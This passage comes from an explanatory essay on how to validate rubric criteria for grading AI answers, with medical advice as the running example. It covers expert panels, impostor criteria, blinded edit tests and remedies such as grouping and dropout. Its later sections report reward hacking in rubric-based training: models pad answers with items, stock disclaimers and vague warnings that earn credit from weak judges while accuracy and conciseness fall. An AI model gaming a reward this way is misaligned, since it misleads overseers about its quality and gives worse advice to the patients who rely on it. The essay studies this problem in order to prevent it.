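| *iRULER* | People using the tool, with a model's help | Essays, for comparison with a model's scores |

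### Counting the votes

Suppose ten physicians review the ibuprofen criterion and eight say it is essential. The content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, turns such a vote into a number:

$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ is the number who say "essential". The ratio in this case is

$$\frac{8-5}{5}=0.6.$$

It would be 1 if all ten said "essential", 0 if five did and −1 if none did.

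The same ratio can be strong or weak evidence depending on the size of the panel. Eight "essential" votes out of ten and four out of five both give 0.6. If the experts voted at random, at least eight of ten would say "essential" about 5% of the time, but at least four of five would say it about 19% of the time.

Real experts don't vote at random, and a shared bias can make them more likely to approve a useless criterion. Suppose physicians tend to approve anything that sounds like good medical advice, and each has an 80% chance of calling such a criterion essential whether or not it improves answers. Then at least eight of ten will approve it about 68% of the time. The ratio can't be used to tell this bias from real support, because it depends only on how many said yes.

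Asking whether a criterion is "essential" also sets a high bar for one that the experts did not think of. PRBench's rubrics include criteria worth 1 to 3 points for optional improvements, and a panel could reasonably call all of them inessential. The ibuprofen criterion might be useful in most answers but essential in only a few. Physicians could instead say how many points it deserves and rate it separately for routine questions and emergencies, much as RAND/UCLA panels rate a treatment separately for each kind of patient.

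### Mixing in impostors

One way to test how easily experts approve criteria is to include some that they ought to reject, as the study of internship objectives did with a bogus objective.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, build this test into their method. For each task, they add three items of each of four kinds and score them exactly like the real criteria. For the ibuprofen question, the four kinds might look like this:

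| Kind of item | Possible example | What a careful reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good criterion from an expert | Gives the maximum daily dose | Approve |
| Criterion from a neighboring field | Says how long to fast before a blood test | Reject |
| Generic statement of quality | Is clear and well organized | Rate below the specific criteria |
| Criterion from a distant field | Cites the relevant tax rule | Reject |

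Experts' approval of the real criteria should be compared with their approval of the generic statements. Suppose eight of ten physicians approve "says which fact about the patient would change the advice". That is very weak evidence for the criterion if seven of ten also approve the generic statements, and much stronger evidence if only two do.

These impostors test only for relevance, and a relevant criterion can still be wrong. A medical review should also include plausible mistakes, such as a criterion that rewards telling patients to take ibuprofen on an empty stomach, and close variants of the proposed criterion, such as "lists every condition that could change the advice". A physician who approves both the proposed criterion and this variant equally strongly probably isn't thinking about how patients would read a long list.

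Aich and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead of human experts for the panel. For each task, the model invented five one-line expert profiles and then voted in each role. For a task about emergency heart care, it invented a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and an auditor. The five votes are not independent opinions because one model cast them all.

The simulated panel did detect some defects. Aich and colleagues took 60 human-written rubrics and had another model damage half of the criteria in a known way. Making criteria easy to satisfy without doing the work lowered the average content validity ratio more than any other kind of damage. So a reviewer may be able to spot some gameable criteria from the wording alone, although deliberately damaged criteria are probably easier to spot than ones a developer wrote in good faith.

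Merging several criteria into one raised the measured relevance of the rubric, even though compound criteria are harder to apply. A merged criterion covers more of the task, so it looks more relevant. Human reviewers could also easily mistake breadth for relevance and prefer a broad criterion like "tailors the advice to the patient" to a narrower one that a judge model could apply consistently.

The panel also disagreed with some of the human authors. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the panel tended to consider the criteria with more points less essential. Aich and colleagues conclude that these rubrics are weighted backward. That may be true of some, but the average correlation between the points and the panel's votes was only 0.195. If a typical rubric has about a dozen criteria, a true correlation that weak would come out negative about a quarter of the time by chance. Even where the disagreement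 is real, the panel could be wrong. Simulated experts are a cheap way to find criteria that need a second look, but their votes can't override the judgment of the people who wrote the criteria.

### How much approval and rejection are worth

Human experts can also approve too readily. The teaching consultants left most of the developers' draft intact, and the dietitians adopted features of whatever answers they had just read. Experts' approval can be unreliable even when they have a reason for it, as the StylEx panel's mistaken explanation of the collarbone attribute showed.

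Mistaken rejections are harder to document because the developer normally drops a criterion once a panel rejects it, so nobody learns whether it would have helped. Experts are still likely to make this mistake when they never knew that a dimension mattered, since they can easily dismiss an unfamiliar idea by saying they have never needed it.

However, experts catch errors that statistical tests would miss or even reward. After reading the nutrition answers, one model added a criterion for explaining how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar. A dietitian added a criterion that the answer should not use the term at all. In mathematics, a model's criterion was that the answer should lay out the next steps in solving an equation, but a teacher wanted it to give only the first step and wait for the student to do it.

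Preference data could easily favor the model in both cases. A student who wants to finish the homework may well choose the complete solution, and a reader may be impressed by a technical term. These preferences would appear again in new data and remain after controlling for length. The teacher objects because they know what the hint is for, and the votes don't record that.

Experts can also reject a false criterion quickly. A chemist would see within seconds that a criterion shouldn't reward the claim that the limewater test is specific to carbon dioxide. When one of the weight-loss answers recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian read it and wrote a criterion against them. The models were given the same answer and did not flag the problem. If the harm is rare or slow to appear, a developer relying on outcome data might need years to discover it.

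A rejection with a specific reason is more useful than a bare approval because a developer can test the reason. If a dietitian says that patients misunderstand "glycemic index", the developer can show some patients an answer with the term and others an answer without it, then ask both groups what they would eat. The value of a bare approval depends on how often the same expert also approves impostor criteria.

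### A blinded review

Experts' approval of a criterion can be tested against how experts judge the work itself. If physicians say that naming a deciding fact matters, physicians who have never heard of the criterion should tend to prefer answers that name one. The projects above each ran part of this test. PRBench had experts vote on criteria, Amazon hid the automated scores, and Aich and colleagues used impostors. A full test would need two separate groups of physicians, one to judge the criterion and one to compare answers without knowing about it.

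The first group of physicians reviews the proposed criterion mixed with existing ones and impostors, in random order and the same format, with no sign of which came from a model. Each physician says whether each criterion is correct, how many points it deserves and when it would do harm. The physicians should have a few days with the list beforehand and a chance to try each criterion on sample answers, because the teaching consultants had neither.

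The second group compares pairs of answers to the same question and chooses the better one without seeing any criteria, as the pathologists in Monza scored slides without knowing which patients had died. In each pair, an editor has changed one answer to meet a criterion and added an equally long passage of general advice to the other. The editor makes similar pairs for the impostors. Language models can do the editing, as they did for Skalnes and colleagues, but someone should check that nothing else changed.

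For each criterion $k$, let $e_k$ be the share of the first group that approves it, and let $b_k$ be the share of pairs in which the second group prefers the answer that meets it. The results can then fall into four groups:

| | Blind judges prefer answers that meet it | Blind judges show no preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers approve** | Good candidate, unless physicians share a bad habit | Probably just sounds sensible, or the effect is small |
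| **Reviewers reject** | Tacit knowledge, or a habit they wouldn't defend | Drop it, unless patients' outcomes suggest otherwise |

The reviewers' reasons help when they reject a criterion but the blind judges prefer answers that meet it. If the reviewers reject "uses a confident tone" because confidence has nothing to do with accuracy, the judges' preference is probably a habit. If they reject the ibuprofen criterion because it would waste time in emergencies, and the judges prefer it only for routine questions, both groups are right and the developer should limit the criterion to those questions.

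To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% to 40% preference, a developer needs about 194 pairs for each criterion, and somewhat more after correcting for the number of criteria. Twenty criteria would take nearly 3,900 comparisons, or about 130 hours at two minutes each. That is a lot of physicians' time, but each comparison is much easier than the task that exhausted the teaching consultants, because it only requires choosing between two short answers.

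The correlation between $e_k$ and $b_k$ across all the criteria shows how well physicians' opinions of criteria match their judgments of answers, and so how far the developer can trust approval in general. If it is high, later criteria may need only the cheaper review. If it is near zero, votes on criteria give the developer very little information. Twenty criteria give only a rough estimate, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.8.

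If there are too few physicians for two groups, the same physicians can compare the answers first and then judge the criteria. Reading the answers may shift their opinions of the criteria, but the reverse order is worse because they would already know what to look for when comparing the answers.

Criteria drift can even be useful after the first vote. If the physicians rejected a criterion that the blind judges favored, the developer can show them the pairs for that criterion and ask them to vote again. The impostors should go through the same process. If approval rises for the proposed criterion but stays flat for the impostors, the physicians have probably recognized something they knew but had never written down. If approval rises for the impostors too, the physicians are just getting used to the list.

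## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the criterion?

A criterion can pass every earlier check and still do harm when a developer trains a model on it. Those checks mostly show that answers meeting the criterion are better than answers that don't. Training helps only if changing an answer to meet the criterion improves it.

Suppose a chatbot writes half of its answers about medicines by working through the patient's situation and half by repeating standard advice. The careful answers name a deciding fact 80% of the time, and 90% of them are good. The standard answers name one 20% of the time, and 50% of them are good. Suppose also that the sentence naming the fact has no effect on patients. The criterion is still informative:

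$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{names a fact})=\frac{0.4\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.5}{0.5}=0.82,$$

compared with 0.58 for the other answers. Anyone choosing between existing answers could sensibly use it. But if the developer rewards the chatbot for naming a fact, the easiest change is to add the sentence to every answer that lacks it. The share of answers that meet the criterion rises from 50% to 100%, while the share of good answers stays at 70%. The criterion also stops being a sign of quality, because every answer now meets it. CAST exposed a worse version of this problem, since the drugs that improved the heartbeat also killed people.

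### Gaming and improvement

Researchers in strategic classification study how people change their behavior when they know how someone will judge them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) ask whether rewarding employees for punctuality makes them more productive. Punctual employees may get more done on average, but someone who starts arriving on time only for the reward may do no extra work.

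Their distinction between gaming and improvement is causal. In both cases a person changes what the rule measures. The change is an improvement if it also raises the quality the rule is meant to reward, and gaming if it doesn't. For a criterion $C$ and quality $Q$, the effect that matters for training is

$$\tau=\mathbb E[Q\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[Q\mid do(C=0)],$$

where $do(C=1)$ means that someone makes the answer meet the criterion, instead of picking out answers that already do. In the chatbot example, the observed difference is 24 percentage points and $\tau$ is zero.

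Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a nontrivial causal inference problem. Roughly, anyone who knows which rewards will produce improvement also knows something about which features affect quality. A developer therefore can't avoid the causal question by collecting more ratings of existing answers. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that methods in this field have to make assumptions about what causes what, and that some rely on a form of experiment.

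One way to test a feature is to reward it and see what happens. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know at first which features matter and learns this from how people respond to the rule. A developer could similarly train a small model on one criterion for a short time and have its answers judged blind. But developers also have an easier option that employers lack, which is to change one sentence of an answer and keep everything else the same.

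### The edit test

The easiest causal test is to add only the feature to an answer, as in the blinded review, and have someone compare the two versions blind. Before training, the developer should also try edits that meet the criterion with as little effort as possible.

For each edit, the developer records the change in the answer's score, $\Delta R$, and the change in its blind rating, $\Delta Q$. Adding "if you have kidney disease, don't take ibuprofen without asking your doctor" should raise both, while adding "your health may affect this advice" should raise neither. If the vague sentence raises the score, training will probably teach the model to write it, because it is easier to write and fits every question.

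*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how edits of this kind, made before any training, changed the reward for a model's answers to 300 medical questions. The reward was a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about 1 point, which is a rough measure of the noise. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one more item and still score higher.

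In the same edits, the share of answers that a judge model considered free of repetition and unhelpful material fell by 17 points when an item was named without analysis. Adding correct material that nobody had requested raised the reward by 22.7 points but lowered this share by 25 points.

The reverse edit, which removes everything an answer needs to meet a criterion, tests the judge model. In *MetaRubric*, GPT-5.5 made this edit to 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the two judge models gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some of the required content may have survived the editing, which would inflate the first two figures. Even so, training on these verdicts would give a model little extra reward for including the content.

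An edit test covers only the tricks that somebody thinks of, and usually only one at a time. Adding one warning to an answer may help a patient, but adding a thirtieth makes the dose hard to find. The developer should therefore repeat the test on answers that are already long.

### Training with a weak judge model

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed what happens over a whole training run. Reward hacking means earning more reward while moving away from the quality that the reward is meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. An answer's reward was

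$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge model decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The second sum rewards an answer for avoiding faults that have negative weights. In these rubrics, though, every weight was positive, so a fault mattered only if a criterion asked for its absence.

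The team compared a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, against a panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts and the strong judge on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at which criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

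$$\text{share incorrect}=\frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}.$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. In medicine under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the panel unanimously rejected most of the model's new credits. In science the share rose from 63% to 75%. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

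Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Scores on HealthBench, which played no part in training, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached a higher score and roughly kept it.

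Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer left unsaid or unsupported, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. A judge could make any of these mistakes when applying the criterion "Says which fact about the patient would change the advice".

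Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing or widened partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

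The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, its score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak judge. The model could often meet the criteria when it knew them, so training partly teaches it to guess what a rubric will contain, for example by including many likely items.

### When the judge is strong but the rubric is incomplete

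A better judge model removed much of the false credit, but the answers still got worse when judged without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the better judge against the original model on 500 questions. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

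The judges without rubrics also rated several quality dimensions from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed after training, for questions like those used in training and for HealthBench conversations.

| Quality dimension | Questions like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
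| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the first set, only completeness rose, perhaps because the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. A language model sorted 12,956 of their criteria. Those that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the total weight, and those that rewarded the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

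For the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues state that this evidence is correlational. They didn't rebalance the rubrics and train again to see whether the decline disappeared, and they ran each configuration only once. The judges on the reference panel were also language models, not physicians. The strong training judge agreed with medical experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did (an agreement score of 80.2 out of 100, against 79.7 to 80.9). Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel called incorrect may therefore have been correct.

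The judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length either. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a defensible view of medical advice, but it favors the original model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some independent support. After similar training of a different model, Qwen3-4B, two other judge models preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. In science, one judge preferred the trained model almost every time, while the other preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. Both strongly preferred the trained model in creative and practical writing. So training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, and whether they seem worse can depend on the judge.

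### Why padding pays

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the form "includes X" and one that says "makes no false claims", all with equal weight. A sound answer includes four of the items and says nothing false. A padded answer includes seven items and makes a false claim. Their scores are

$$\frac{4+1}{10}=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{7+0}{10}=0.7.$$

Every criterion here could be perfectly reasonable and every verdict correct, yet training would favor the padded answer.

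Giving the last criterion more weight can make the sound answer win, but the model may still pad. If that criterion is worth $w$ points and the others 1 point each, the sound answer wins only if $4+w>7$, so $w$ has to exceed 3. If an extra item has a probability $p$ of introducing the first false claim, adding it changes the score by $1-pw$ points on average. With $w=3$, adding any item that has less than a one-in-three chance of being wrong raises the average score. If the judge model detects only half of all false claims, that threshold rises to two in three. Once an answer contains one false claim, adding more doesn't lower the score further.

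In an experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting the criteria also didn't make the trained model's answers more appropriate. The experiment tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria.

### Four remedies from 2026

Four groups of researchers tried more substantial changes. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine into a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, and *MetaRubric* revises the criteria as training proceeds. The projects used different models and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies.

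| Remedy | Main result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial repair (*Rubric Armor*) | Best trained model in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics |
| Grouping criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Appropriateness of 36.8, against 26.0 with a weighted sum and 54.1 before training |
| Random dropout (*Rubric Dropout*) | Late in training, up to 3 points higher on hard HealthBench questions and 7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions |
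| Adapting the rubric (*MetaRubric*) | 2.5 to 3.2 points higher for accuracy on hard HealthBench questions than training with a fixed judge |

**Grouping** deals most directly with the ten-criterion problem. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and a group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$\tilde s_k=\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i,$$

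where $I_k$ is the $k$-th group and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$. Suppose the sound answer's four items are the essential ones, and the developer groups them with "makes no false claims". The sound answer still scores 0.5. The padded answer loses the whole group, and its extra items earn nothing unless it includes all five of the optional ones.

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. But rewriting wasn't essential in medicine. Grouping the original criteria word for word raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and having the judge give one overall score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Limiting the length of answers raised it only to 27.1. The larger gains seem to depend on no criterion earning points by itself. In science, however, using the original wording recovered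 much less than ProRubric did.

Appropriateness here means the score a language model gave on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. The trained models still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. Extra groups still add points, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting everything into one group removes that incentive, but then in about two thirds of the sets of answers sampled for a question, every answer received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

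**Dropout** works differently. At each training step, the reward ignores a random share $f$ of the criteria, and all answers to the same question face the same remaining ones. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time. If $u$ is an answer's advantage over the other answers to the same question, its mean and variance under dropout are

$$\mathbb E[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2,$$

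where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ lies from the group's average. The reward becomes noisiest for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion.

However, the average advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the training algorithm then rescales it. The padded answer in the ten-criterion example would still score higher on average. Dropout can discourage narrow tricks, but it can't add a penalty that is missing from the rubric.

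In the medical tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria gave the best results, and dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. The largest gain was on criteria about the patient's context, which are similar to the ibuprofen criterion. Answers met 44.0% of these instead of 31.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model showed almost no such gain. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a remaining duplicate still rewards the same trick.

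Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% late in training with dropout and 50.4% without. But the run without dropout had earlier peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it in time would have helped more than adding dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, but the warning sign from Mahmoud and colleagues could help.

Like the online method of Rezaei and colleagues, *MetaRubric* adapts the rubric, but it mainly rewrites and reweights existing criteria. It accepts new wording only if the judge's verdicts then agree better with a reference panel. It also limits the credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it.

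The method also pairs each training question with a version that differs in one relevant fact and has a rubric adjusted for that fact. This suits the ibuprofen criterion particularly well because a good answer should differ between a patient with healthy kidneys and one with kidney disease, while a stock warning would be the same for both.

The final rubric was much less useful without the process that produced it. A new model trained on it scored 9.04 for accuracy on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 8.83 before training and 13.02 with the full method. Ordinary training on the original rubric scored 10.56. The revisions seem to have corrected one model's errors at particular points in training, so they aren't evidence that the revised criteria are better in general. A different training algorithm scored 13.28 with this model without any adaptation. The researchers ran each configuration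 only once.

**Adversarial repair** automates the search for easy edits. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is bad in some way. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, another model confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric until the answer loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric doesn't catch the error because it checks only the capital.

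A model might game the ibuprofen criterion by ending its answer with "this advice may change if you have a medical condition". The criterion could be changed to "names a fact that matters for this medicine and says what the patient should do differently". This version is harder to fake and probably closer to what helps patients.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers. The evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is indirect. The trained models did well on tests that adjust for length and formatting, but nobody measured false credit during training. The method also relies on language models to recognize serious defects, so it can miss defects they overlook.

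### Invalid, or in need of companions?

A criterion may be sound even if a model gets worse after training on it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same criteria with the same wording gave different results depending on how they were combined. The edit test helps find the cause.

A criterion that rewards naming the deciding fact is a poor training target if adding that fact to an answer, with nothing else changed, doesn't improve the answer. The criterion might still be useful for comparing answers from models that weren't trained on it. The exception is a fact that helps only together with something else, such as an instruction about what to do instead. In that case, one criterion should require both.

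If the edit helps but the trained model gets worse, the developer should read what the model now writes. If vague warnings earn credit, the criterion is probably worded too loosely or the judge is too weak. If the model gives real deciding facts but they crowd out the dose, the criterion probably needs a companion criterion, such as "gives the dose before any exceptions".

In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a companion criterion to every medical rubric, asking whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall. However, the new criterion closely resembled what the test measured. It also seems to have been applied mainly as a penalty for bulk. The judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after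 rubric terms were added to them, and only 57% after their key sentence was deleted.

There is a risk in this line of reasoning, because a developer can excuse any failed criterion by saying that it lacked the right companion. To test the excuse, the developer can name the companion in advance and train four models, with and without each of the two criteria. Let $Q_{11}$ be the blind quality rating after training with both, and $Q_{01}$ the rating with only the companion. The new criterion's contribution is

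$$Q_{11}-Q_{01},$$

and not the difference from a model trained with neither, which would give it credit for the companion's work.

This experiment is expensive and not very sensitive. In the medical experiments with grouping and weighted sums, appropriateness typically varied by two or three points between runs that differed only in their random seed. With three runs of each kind, a difference of less than five or six points could easily be due to chance, and one criterion among thirty will seldom have an effect that large. Developers could reserve the experiment for heavily weighted criteria or whole batches of new ones, and rely on edits for the rest.
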